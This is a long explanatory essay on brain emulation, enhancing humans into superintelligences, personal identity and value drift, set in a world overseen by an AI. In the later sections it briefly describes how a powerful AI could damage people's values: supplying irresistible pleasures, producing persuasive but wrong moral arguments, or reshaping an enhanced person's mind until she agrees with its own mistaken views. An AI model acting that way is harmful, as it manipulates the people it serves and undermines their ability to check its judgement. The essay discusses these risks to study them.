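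A brain map is only the start of an emulation, as a fruit fly demonstration showed in March 2026. The startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system more modestly. Engineers connected an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to an existing model of its body. When virtual dust lands on the fly, the program activates the neurons that would sense it. The program then simulates 15 milliseconds of brain activity, reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly.

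*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the announcement, objects that the body model could already walk and groom. The brain model selects from a few movements, and the roughly 15,000 neurons that coordinate a real fly's legs are missing. A script that made the fly groom when there is dust and eat when there is sugar would produce much the same video. Eon Systems concedes much of this. Its engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, the simulated fly's visual activity has little effect on its behavior, and the model mostly leaves out learning and hormones.

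The brain model itself, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, is a more serious achievement. It predicts which neurons will respond when a fly tastes sugar. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes how scientists tested the predictions by using light to activate particular cells in living flies. The tests confirmed some predictions but not others. The article also explains how little of the model comes from measurement. The map supplies the connections and the number of synapses, but the model gives every neuron the same firing threshold and timing because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

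Researchers have also built larger models, but with less knowledge of the wiring. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Asimov Press says that they used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate about five minutes of brain activity, at 1/120th of normal speed. They estimated the wiring from a scan of one author's brain that was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The experiment is evidence that computers can run a simulation of that size, but not that anyone could reproduce a particular person in one.

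*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of a longer report, names experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best results cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the nervous system in *C. elegans*. These recordings are too slow to catch individual signals and last hours at most. Scientists also know little about the hundreds of chemicals that adjust how neural circuits behave, and most models have no realistic way to learn, which an emulated person would need to do to become superintelligent.

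Forecasts vary considerably by source. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. That looks very optimistic if mapping the brain alone would take five years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that emulations of insects and small fish could arrive within the decade. For humans, both Asimov Press and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggest a few decades. Other groups are trying to model the human brain by training on data instead of copying its wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect such data over five years, and reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Such a twin would be a simulation by the definition above unless it also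 reproduced the causes of the brain's activity.

### What a superintelligence could speed up

All these forecasts assume human researchers. An overseeing AI could probably remove the obstacles that come down to labour and money, such as checking traced neurons, designing better microscopes and building enough storage. It might also solve the problem that Zanichelli and colleagues treat as most basic, working out a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. They expect physical limits to keep recordings of whole mammalian brains extremely difficult, so a human emulation would have to rely on such inferences for most of its neurons. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at making them, but that follows only from the definition of superintelligence, and no one has shown that the inference is possible.

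Intelligence alone wouldn't remove every obstacle. If the chemicals that preserve a brain destroy a detail that a memory depends on, even a superintelligence couldn't recover it from a scan. Children with edited genes would still need years to grow up. The hardest constraint may be moral. To find out which biological details an emulation needs, someone has to build emulations that omit some of them, and a faulty emulation of a human might suffer. An aligned AI could refuse to do that. It might then have to learn what it could from flies and fish, and wait until it was confident that the first human upload would work.

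### Why a larger mind might want different things

A perfect upload would still have an ordinary human mind. In his 2009 essay *Growing Up is Hard*, Yudkowsky explains why the next step, enlarging that mind, could change what it cares about. Each part of the brain evolved alongside the others and works properly only while they behave as usual, so enlarging one part changes the conditions for all the rest. The brain did not evolve to be easy to upgrade, so there is no reason to expect that it will be.

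Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with it are extremely sociable, often speak early and fluently, and as children lack the usual fear of strangers, but many can't do simple arithmetic or puzzles with shapes. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who attributes some of these traits to a change in proportions: the rear of the cortex is smaller than usual and the frontal part is not, so signals from the front prevail over those from the rear more often. The syndrome suggests that enlarging the frontal cortex to improve on a human could also change whom a person trusts. Enlarging it might seem the way to make such an improvement because a larger frontal cortex is roughly what separates humans from chimpanzees.

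Yudkowsky's other example is psychosis, in which a chemical imbalance too slight for researchers to identify with confidence can make an ordinary student believe that everyone around him is part of a conspiracy. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain tolerates only a narrow range of conditions and that each enhancement moves it further outside that range. The first change might work and the sixth might fail because the earlier five have used up the brain's tolerance. Some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear, and a person might not notice her goals changing if they shifted only slightly at each step.

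Some of his readers thought he had made the brain sound too delicate. People often recover abilities after severe brain injuries, and one reader suggested that the brain could adapt to a slightly larger frontal cortex if it had a few years before the next addition. Others questioned the Williams example. One said that closer study finds grammatical errors in the speech of people with the syndrome, so they may be less gifted at language than they seem. These are fair criticisms of the example, but recovery from injury shows only that the brain can make up for a loss, and nobody knows how it would respond to a large gain.

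Another reader objected that people's goals change throughout ordinary life, and that people are usually pleased because their goals have improved by their new standards. He expected them to feel the same after an upgrade. Someone replied that few people turn into psychotic sadists in ordinary life, and that hardly any of those who do have godlike powers. Another reader gave what seems the better answer, that being pleased afterwards proves very little, since a person who deleted her own intelligence wouldn't regret it either. The objection does show that not every change of goals is a disaster, since many adults care about things that would have bored them at fifteen. Value drift, as defined here, covers only changes that the earlier self would not have approved of, and even some of those may turn out well.

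Yudkowsky's warning is mainly for people who try to enhance themselves without help. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could do it properly, by altering one part of the brain while adjusting the five that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. In a secured world such an AI exists, so the danger of clumsy surgery is much smaller. But a person who wants to become superintelligent in order to check the AI's work would first have to let the AI rebuild her mind. If the AI were subtly wrong about what is good for people, it could make the same mistake while rebuilding her, and she might end up fully agreeing with it.

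### What dopamine drugs do to motives

Some medical evidence suggests that a small change to the brain can alter what people want. Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

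Daniel Weintraub and colleagues measured how common this is in the DOMINION study, published in 2010 as *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*. They assessed 3,090 treated patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada, using standard questionnaires and diagnostic criteria for the four behaviours, and found at least one disorder in 13.6% of them. Compulsive buying affected 5.7%, problem gambling 5.0%, binge eating 4.3% and compulsive sexual behaviour 3.5%, and some patients had more than one. Of the patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one disorder, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one.

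The study observed patients at one point in time, after their doctors had chosen their treatment, so the difference might partly reflect which patients receive which drug. Younger patients, for instance, had higher rates of these disorders. Still, the gap is large, and the disorders often subside after doctors reduce or stop the agonist, which is the usual treatment. A common explanation is that the disease damages the brain's movement circuits more than its reward circuits, so a dose that restores the movement circuits overstimulates the reward circuits. If that is right, it is very close to what Yudkowsky feared, since correcting one part of the brain disturbs another that was working adequately.

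This evidence is a limited guide to growth, because the patients were ill and the drug did not make them more intelligent. More than four out of five patients on agonists showed none of the disorders, and the study found that a family history of gambling problems was among the factors that raised the risk. The same modification could therefore be harmless for some people and ruinous for others, which would make it hard to approve a method of growth for everybody after trying it on a few. Patients also reported their own behaviour, so the researchers could have missed anyone who did not recognise the change or hid it.

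One of Yudkowsky's readers described a milder case of his own. An antidepressant had improved his energy and mood but also made him prone to pointless arguments, and he doubted he would have noticed the stubbornness if he were less introspective. This is only one anecdote, but it raises the question of whether people could keep their values steady by watching themselves closely.

### Could people keep themselves on course?

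Millidge thinks that keeping enhanced humans aligned would be harder than aligning an AI. Engineers know how an AI learns because they built the learning algorithm. They choose its training data and can read at least some of its reasoning. They can pause it, return it to an earlier state, run copies through different tests and adjust its internal settings directly. If one version turns out well, they can copy it exactly.

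They could do almost none of this with the people Millidge has in mind, who are the products of genetic selection. Nobody knows in comparable detail how the human brain learns. No scanner can detect a plot, and people know when they are being scanned. Children find their own sources of information and sometimes conclude the opposite of what they have been taught. Each child is also different, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the next. Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of the new generation turned out to be high-functioning sociopaths with IQs of 300 who were plotting to take over. He mentions execution, permanent imprisonment and brainwashing, and concludes that all three lead towards dystopia.

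His argument is much weaker for uploads. An upload could be as easy to pause, copy and restore as an AI, and Millidge acknowledges that neuroscience good enough to do these things to a brain would amount to uploading. A secured world would also have an overseeing AI that understood brains better than today's neuroscientists do. But two of the difficulties he raises would remain. An emulation reproduces a brain without explaining it, so engineers could run a woman's mind without knowing where to look for her values. Most people also have few qualms about resetting a computer program that misbehaves, but resetting an upload against her will might amount to killing her.

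*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful. People have some access to their own minds and can deliberately guide how their values change, though few try, and fewer still combine the effort with a good knowledge of neuroscience and evolutionary psychology. The author expects that a person who became more intelligent would also get better at this, so her values would become more stable. Most of the bad habits a self-modifying mind might fall into, such as wireheading (stimulating one's own reward circuits), would also make it less capable. A person who wireheads is unlikely to conquer the world. The post describes a patient with an electrode in her brain who neglected all her obligations to keep pressing the button that gave her erotic pleasure.

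Changes that leave a person fully capable are more worrying, such as the post's example of lower empathy for outsiders. The author would reduce the risk by choosing people with long records of helping others, and by enlarging several people's minds together so that no one goes astray alone. The author admits having no tools for changes that are harder to foresee. One commenter thinks kindness is too vague to survive great growth, because a kind mind might decide to do more good by replacing existing people with happier ones. He puts more trust in people who have kept costly promises when they expected nothing in return. The author doubts that a kind mind would kill anybody.

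The post also uses "value stability" in a special sense. It is about people who would become superintelligent before any AI did, then take some decisive action to protect humanity while it settled its values. A person's values count as stable if she would carry out that task, so she could have stable values and still change in many ways that her earlier self would have hated. In a secured world the task is already done, so it would no longer be a reason to accept such changes.

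The main weakness of the argument is that a person may see a problem in her own mind without being able to fix it. The post itself notes that people with depression say they want to enjoy what they used to enjoy, but can't. Its author replies that direct access to the brain's settings would probably cure most depression. That may be true, but the cure would then come from editing the brain rather than from introspection, and a person who can edit more of her mind can also do more damage if her judgement is wrong.

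A person's ability to introspect would also have to improve at least as fast as the rest of her mind. A mind a thousand times larger has far more in it to examine, and enlarging it would also alter the ability to introspect. If her standards had shifted along with her desires, she could examine herself with superhuman care and find nothing wrong. The same commenter therefore suggested changing small parts one at a time and keeping an earlier version of the person to judge each change and reverse it if necessary.

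## Would the superintelligence still be the person who chose to grow?

The woman who asks the overseeing AI for a mind a thousand times larger presumably expects to be the one who has it. If the change kills her and leaves a superintelligence with her name and memories, the AI will have let her be replaced, and she will never hear the music she wanted to hear. The philosopher Susan Schneider explains this using essential properties, the features a thing can't lose without ceasing to exist. An espresso machine still exists after someone switches it off, but not after it melts. Schneider (2008) argues in *Future Minds* that knowingly choosing an enhancement that removes one of your essential properties would be "tantamount to suicide", however intelligent the resulting being.

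Whether the person who chose to grow survives is a separate question from whether the result is safe. If a perfect replica replaced a kind woman, it would be as kind as she was, and the rest of the world might not notice that she had died.

### What survival requires

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. An upload that wasn't conscious would have no experiences, so becoming one would be much like dying. But consciousness isn't enough to make an upload the same person. A molecule-for-molecule twin of a woman would be conscious and think just as she does, yet killing the woman would still end her life.

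Philosophers disagree about what else it takes to remain the same person. Biological theorists say that a person survives only as long as her brain or living body does. Psychological theorists say that she survives as long as her memories, intentions and character carry on, with each stage of her mind causing the next. Many enthusiasts for enhancement hold a version of the psychological view that Schneider calls patternism, on which a person is a pattern of computation that now runs on a brain and could run on something else. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% towards a biological one. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, and 38% favoured the view that the traveller survives, while 31% favoured the view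 that the traveller dies.

Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, argues that identity is not what people should care about. Suppose surgeons move each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. They could live at opposite ends of the earth, so they are two people. He can't be identical to both, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. Yet he would have survived if only one half had made it across, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. Parfit compares regarding the operation as death to refusing a drug that doubles your remaining years because you think it will kill you. The only difference is that the operation's extra years run side by side. Parfit concludes that what matters is a set of psychological relations. A person can have these relations to more than one successor,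 and most of them, unlike identity, come in degrees.

### Sudden uploading

Suppose a machine destroys the woman's brain while scanning it and starts an upload a minute later. A biological theorist would say she is dead, while a psychological theorist would probably say she has survived, provided the upload is conscious. Parfit would probably say she has kept what matters, since his paper *On "The importance of self-identity"* (1971) argues that a kind of resurrection without the original body would be as good as survival.

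The usual objection starts from a case in which the scanner leaves the brain intact. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, retells part of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer him into an android. He comes out of the scanner still ill and lives out his days on the moon, while the android takes over his possessions and legal identity. Schneider thinks it obvious that the man on the moon is Sullivan and the android is somebody else. If so, the android wouldn't have been Sullivan even if the scan had destroyed the original, because whether one creature is Sullivan can't depend on the death of another. She considers adding to patternism a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, but that would rule out surviving by uploading.

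Closest-continuer theories accept what Schneider rejects, that a person's survival can depend on whether someone else exists. On these theories, a person survives as whoever most closely continues them, so the android would be Sullivan if the man on the moon didn't exist. Chalmers thinks optimists about uploading do better to follow Parfit and treat the scan as a division, in which Sullivan survives as both the man and the android. Goldwater replies in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object, like a book that exists in many copies, whereas the leading theories of identity treat a mind as one particular thing. Chalmers leans towards optimism about sudden destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

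If the overseeing AI learned to scan brains harmlessly, nobody would have to die. But the woman would get up from the scanner with her mind unchanged, and a new superintelligence would remember asking to become one. She might reasonably feel that someone else had received what she asked for.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people can see that uploading is a bad bet without settling any of this. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) starts from John Searle's argument that computers only manipulate symbols and understand nothing. If Searle is right, an upload has no conscious thoughts and the person is dead. If the futurist Ray Kurzweil is right, the person lives on with a far better mind. Agar says that even someone 80% confident in Kurzweil should refuse to upload, because by the time uploading is possible, people will probably have very long, healthy lives to lose, and modest enhancements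 will already satisfy most of their desires.

This argument suits a secured world well, because the overseeing AI could keep people healthy for centuries without uploading them. *Searle's Wager*, a reply to Agar, objects that so many actions carry some risk of death that nobody could avoid them all. That is a good objection to refusing every risk, but it doesn't show that someone should accept a one-in-five chance of death. Agar's argument is weaker against a person who mainly wants experiences that need a much larger mind, since modest enhancements wouldn't give her those.

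### One neuron at a time

Chalmers thinks replacing the brain gradually is the safest way to upload. He imagines a man called Dave who has 1% of his brain replaced each month by a circuit that does exactly the same job. After 100 months Dave has no neurons left, though he has behaved normally throughout.

Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Dave would stay fully conscious than that his consciousness would vanish all at once or fade. If it vanished all at once, one tiny component would make the difference between a full mind and none. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Agar takes fading more seriously. He compares it to Alzheimer's disease in a patient who doesn't notice her mind shrinking because an implanted assistant supplies everything she forgets. Asking uploads whether they are conscious wouldn't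 settle the question, since Searle would expect even unconscious uploads to say yes. An overseeing AI would face the same difficulty unless it had a theory of consciousness far better than ours.

Chalmers argues that if Dave stays conscious, he is probably still Dave. Replacing 1% of a brain doesn't seem to turn one person into another. If A is B and B is C, then A is C, so the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one of these small replacements kills him, or that he can survive partially. Chalmers then imagines speeding up the process from months to hours to seconds. He can't find a point at which Dave would no longer survive, which gives him an argument that Dave would survive sudden uploading too.

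Schneider uses almost the same case against patternism. Once the last neuron is gone, the patient consists entirely of new matter, like a replica built from a scan, which she has already argued is someone else. Yet it would be absurd to name the percentage of replacement at which the patient became a replica. She and Chalmers both assume that no small replacement could make the difference, but her argument starts from the replica, while his starts from the original patient. They disagree about whether the final patient is like a replica. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual uploading by appeal to immanent causation, roughly the way a thing's earlier states bring about its own later ones. A brain keeps running while it is gradually replaced, whereas a scan leaves only a record from which someone has to start a new process. That seems a good reason to treat the cases differently,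 at least for anyone who thinks a person is an ongoing process.

Someone with a strictly biological view of personal identity could still say that Dave dies at some point, since circuits are not living tissue, but would struggle to say when. On Parfit's view, the question doesn't need an answer, because Dave's memories, plans and character are intact at every stage and he has therefore lost nothing that matters.

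### A thousand years of small improvements

Dave ends up no cleverer because his new parts do only what the old ones did, whereas someone who wants to grow needs parts that do more. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that she would survive even a complete change of mental architecture, if it happened one component at a time with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. Schneider is less sure. She imagines someone who adds an internet connection to her retina in 2025, keeps adding circuitry, and by 2600 is intellectually no different from a superintelligent machine. A patternist can say that a person survives having worn cells repaired but not having her childhood memories erased. But the path to superintelligence may well consist of changes between these extremes, such as adding a memory chip or a new sense, and Schneider says that patternists have no principled way to classify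 them.

The philosopher Thomas Reid described a related problem in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, becomes an officer who remembers the flogging, and later becomes a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If shared memory makes them the same person, the general both is and isn't the boy. Parfit's distinction between connectedness and continuity helps explain this case. Two selves are connected if one directly remembers the other's experiences, carries out the other's intentions or shares the other's lasting traits. They are continuous if overlapping chains of these connections link them. The general is continuous with the boy but only weakly connected to him.

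Parfit thinks connectedness is the more important of the two, and it can fade almost to nothing. If a person keeps 99% of her connections to her first self each year and never regains any, she has about 0.004% left after a thousand years. If she keeps 99.9%, she has about 37%. These rates are invented to illustrate how much small differences in the rate of change matter. *Parfit on Identity and Continuity*, a set of lecture notes, lists a very similar case among Parfit's examples, in which bodies live forever while their personalities shift. Parfit also imagines beings who reproduce by dividing, and says that one of them would be as distant from a remote enough descendant as Parfit is from his great-great-grandson.

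A superintelligence could presumably keep perfect records of its human past, but Agar thinks they wouldn't prevent the fading. The philosopher John Danaher explains why in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. People reconstruct memories from what they know and care about now, rather than replaying them like film. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he was writing, and was proud of it, but an enhanced Danaher might find the ride too trivial to be worth remembering. The woman's successor could likewise look up her wedding and feel nothing about it.

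Parfit remarks, however, that only the very self-satisfied would regard a change in some of their traits and desires as death. A biological theorist would say more simply that the woman survives if she keeps her living brain for the whole thousand years, however little she comes to resemble her earlier self. That won't reassure someone who also wants her loves and projects to survive.

### Agar's case for staying human

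Agar cares most about this kind of loss. The catalogue description of *Humanity's end* (Agar, 2010) quotes the philosopher Neil Levy's summary of the book's central claim, that the value of experiences is relative to a species and we therefore have a strong reason to remain human. *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar, 2014) gives examples. We care about Jane Austen's novels because of what we learn from them about human beings, and we care about distinctively human ways of loving our families. Agar says that neither a posthuman nor a chimpanzee is objectively inferior, but that his own values make it unwise for him to become either.

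Danaher asked why a gradual transition, with strong links between stages, wouldn't solve the problem. Agar answers that dementia can be gradual too, and people rightly try to prevent it. This is a good reply to the claim that slow changes are harmless, but it doesn't show that growth resembles dementia, which takes abilities away without adding any.

Agar accepts that an adult's judgement has authority over her childhood choices, because most children want to grow up. Parents stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army because her adult self will be better informed and would probably reject the choice. Agar says that for adults who expect radical enhancement, a future enhanced self's information would likewise bear on whether their present choices were good for them. He denies the enhanced self's authority only over people who don't expect to be enhanced. His argument therefore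 helps someone who wants to stay human to resist pressure to grow, but it does much less to show that a woman who has always wanted to grow is making a mistake.

### Consent to what no one can foresee

Even if the woman would survive, she still has to decide whether the new life would be good for her. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some decisions like this in the ordinary way. Certain experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise, as when someone who has only seen black and white first sees red. Some also change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have accepted and tell you it's wonderful, but they are judging as vampires. You can't know what it is like until you have done it, and by then you will have a vampire's preferences. Having a first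 child is a more familiar case.

Becoming superintelligent would be an extreme change. Agar argues that people considering uploading can't choose from a superintelligence's point of view, just as someone who isn't rich can't choose from the point of view of a billionaire, who may think a million dollars hardly worth having. He adds that most parents would find the thought of no longer caring about their children as chilling as the thought of being unable to protect them.

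The overseeing AI could help by predicting how satisfied the woman would be, but she would still have to decide whether to trust her future self's satisfaction or her present fears. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. That gives the woman a reason to say yes, though the discovery may not be a happy one. Consent can't require being able to imagine the outcome, since then nobody could consent to parenthood. She can understand that the change may be irreversible and may alter whom she loves, and still accept it. Her consent is more doubtful if nobody has told her that she might not survive.

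### A chain of approved steps

The obvious remedy is to grow a little at a time. The woman enlarges her mind by a few per cent, lives with it for a year, and then decides whether to go on. Each step is close enough to her present life for her to imagine it fairly well, and she can stop whenever she likes. However, her preferences can still change along the way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that her concern for people who haven't grown starts at 100. She would give up one point for a noticeably better mind, but would refuse any change that lowered her concern by 30 points or more. Each year the AI offers her an improvement that lowers it by one point, and she judges the offer by the same rule, counting from her current level. She accepts every time. After sixty years her concern is at 40, a drop her original self would have refused. If each step needs approval only from the self just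 before it, no step counts as value drift, even though the total change does by her original self's standard.

The chain fails because approval, unlike identity, isn't transitive. Chalmers can conclude that Dave is still Dave after a hundred small replacements because identity carries over from each step to the next. Slow growth may therefore be the best way for the woman to survive, but it could also easily turn her into someone she would never have agreed to become. If she were offered the whole change at once, her original self would at least have to consider the end result.

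Adding up the losses would help. The AI could forecast the whole path before she starts, or compare each proposed step with the original woman instead of her latest version. If she were an upload, a saved copy of her first self could judge each step, as the commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposed. But this gives a veto to the self who knows least, and Agar's example of the eight-year-old shows why the earlier self shouldn't always decide. The copy might refuse because the later woman had become callous, or because she had learned something the copy couldn't follow. Teaching the copy enough to tell which was true would start changing the copy too.

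Danaher suggests thinking of such choices as a game against one's future self. A person who expects to crave cigarettes later can avoid starting or bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens. The woman could set terms at the beginning, agreeing to learn anything but never to lose her love for her daughter. Sixty years later, her successor might ask the AI to release her from those terms, using an argument that the woman who set them could not have understood.

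## Would human values be safe in a far more powerful mind?

Suppose the woman in the secured world gets a mind a thousand times larger, but is still the same person and cares about exactly the same things. Her neighbours might still have reason to worry. They knew her when she was about as powerful as they were, had to get on with people, and could be arrested. Nobody, including her, has seen what she would do without those limits.

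### Slightly different values, taken to extremes

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a well-known argument about AI and asks whether it also applies to people. The argument, which he draws from Yudkowsky's work, is that an AI with slightly wrong values would make a future worth almost nothing if it had the power to remake the universe. The standard example is a "paperclip maximiser", a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The "atheism" of the title is a refusal to trust other minds with great power. Applied to humans, the argument goes like this:

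1. Some very powerful agent will eventually reshape everything within reach to fit its own values as closely as possible.
2. If those values are even slightly wrong, the result will be almost worthless.
3. People's values differ slightly, and would still differ after reflection (working out what one would value after learning more and thinking longer).
4. So a future shaped by one person would be almost worthless by the standards of nearly everyone else.

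The second step rests on extremal Goodhart, in which two goals that agree in ordinary cases diverge when someone pursues one of them to the extreme. Among the options that people normally face, whatever is good by one set of values tends to be good by a similar set. A superintelligence can choose from vastly more options, most of them unlike anything anyone has considered. If the two sets no longer agree about those options, we can't infer anything about a future's worth by one set from its being the best possible by the other, so we should expect it to be about as good by the first set as a random arrangement of matter.

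Imperfect agreement isn't enough to cause this. Suppose two people's ratings of possible futures follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. If one of them picks a future that she rates five standard deviations above the mean, the other will on average rate it 4.5 above the mean, which is still very high. For extremal Goodhart to apply, the correlation has to break down among unfamiliar futures. Carlsmith says that anyone who relies on the argument needs to explain much more about when and why that happens.

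Carlsmith does offer some reasons to think this happens between humans. Yudkowsky holds that the future would lose all its value if it lacked any one of several things, such as boredom (without which people might repeat one perfect experience forever) or contact with reality. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition, or with bliss inside a simulation. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be as bad as paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city and then split. Followers of almost any system agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But taken to the extreme, one system might recommend filling the universe with drugged rats, and another might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes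 of semiprecious stone.

Carlsmith's clearest example compares two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think in similar ways and read the same blogs, and in ordinary life they would mostly support the same policies. The table uses invented numbers to show how their preferences diverge.

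| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 100 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Cure a disease | 110 | 30 | 80 | −30 |
| Fill the galaxies with bliss | 1,000,000 | 1 | 999,999 | −1 |
| Painlessly end all life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classical utilitarian and the negative utilitarian would both rather cure the disease than leave things as they are. Given all four options, the negative utilitarian would choose to end all life, which the classical utilitarian considers the worst option. Classical utilitarians might also disagree with each other, since each could settle on a slightly different idea of the best possible pleasure and regard the others' versions as a waste of matter.

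If tiny differences in values matter so much, a person should consider only her present self a safe ruler. She shouldn't trust even her future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly.

Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He is exploring where certain assumptions lead, and he thinks all of them are open to question. He also thinks that a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, both at leaving other people alive and at making the future a good place to live. He is wary of even asking how much one would like the universe somebody else would make as its dictator, because we never hold our neighbours to such an extraordinarily high standard. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he doubts that AIs built with present methods would want a world that humans find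 worthless, partly because their training begins with a vast amount of human material. If that is a reason to worry less about AIs, it presumably applies more strongly to superintelligences that started out human.

He also mentions a reply by the researcher Katja Grace. Human faces could be called "fragile" too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Small errors in copying something complicated don't usually remove an essential part. Similarly, two people who grew up in the same town may differ in their values, but probably neither lacks all concern for consciousness.

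In a secured world, the first step is also false while the overseeing AI stays in charge, because nobody can reshape everything to suit themselves. A person's odd views about pleasure would affect only what she controls. The argument becomes relevant again if she becomes too powerful for the AI to stop.

### People are only tested on ordinary lives

Carlsmith's argument is about how people would judge one another's futures. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, worries instead that a person with great power might go wrong by her own standards, even if no one had altered her values.

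Dai put this to DeepMind's safety researchers in a comment on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a post announcing a plan to train AI systems from human feedback. The plan assumed the human giving the feedback was safe. He replied that we only know people to be safe in a narrow range of situations, and that they seem very likely to become unsafe if they are quickly moved far outside it. Engineers call such a change distributional shift. For example, a robot trained to clean factories may do something dangerous in an office. Dai thinks human values probably have the same weakness, because evolution and upbringing shaped them for the lives people have led.

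Issawiki's *Human safety problem* collects several statements of this view. One describes a human as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands" that has passed some tests, but only on a very narrow set of inputs. This is a useful way to think about the woman. We may know that she is patient with her children and honest about money, but we don't know what she would do if she could copy her children, or if money no longer meant anything to her.

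Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the agenda, agreed that the problem was obviously important but said it was outside the scope of the work. He wanted to first solve the problem of aligning one AI with one user, which he considered the hardest technical part. Dai answered that the two problems can't be fully separated. Suppose the user is an AI whose goals yield sensible answers in familiar cases, and either "I don't know" or a random answer in all others. A helper that faithfully pursued those goals in unfamiliar cases would be aligned in a literal sense, but most people would still think it had failed.

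Dai describes several ways an aligned AI could damage people's values without meaning to. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could offer them pleasures that parts of their minds couldn't resist, like far stronger versions of today's addictive games. In trying to find out what people want most, it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a system fail badly. It might also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely convincing, either because people had asked for them or because it sincerely wanted to help. Growing into a superintelligence would bring most of these dangers at once, because a person would gain new powers and new pleasures and could come up with persuasive bad arguments herself.

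One of Dai's readers asked how someone's values could be wrong in this way. We can tell that a computer has misread a picture because people can see what the picture shows, but if a person's values are the standard, there is nothing to check them against. The best answer may be that people already check what they value in one state of mind against what they value in another. A gambling addict wants to keep playing, but most mornings he wishes he didn't. So even without an outside standard, it makes sense to worry about a change that would leave a person sure of something she would reject in nearly any other state of mind. Dai's position is still harder to state for values than for pictures, because two states of mind can disagree without either being clearly mistaken.

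Another writer on the same forum asks whether it would be good for the world if one of your friends became ten times more intelligent, or could stop time for everyone but himself and a laptop. The writer expects it to be bad on the whole, reasoning that people are not very good at achieving their goals, so their helpful and harmful actions largely cancel out. A much more capable friend would act more effectively, and his mistakes would matter more. This is only an intuition, and it seems to count equally against any great increase in competence, including some that turned out well.

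### Instinct or reflection?

Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, thinks reflection is the danger and instinct is the safety mechanism, because reflection leads people to different conclusions, some of them terrible, and instinct holds them back. Someone may conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but still feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

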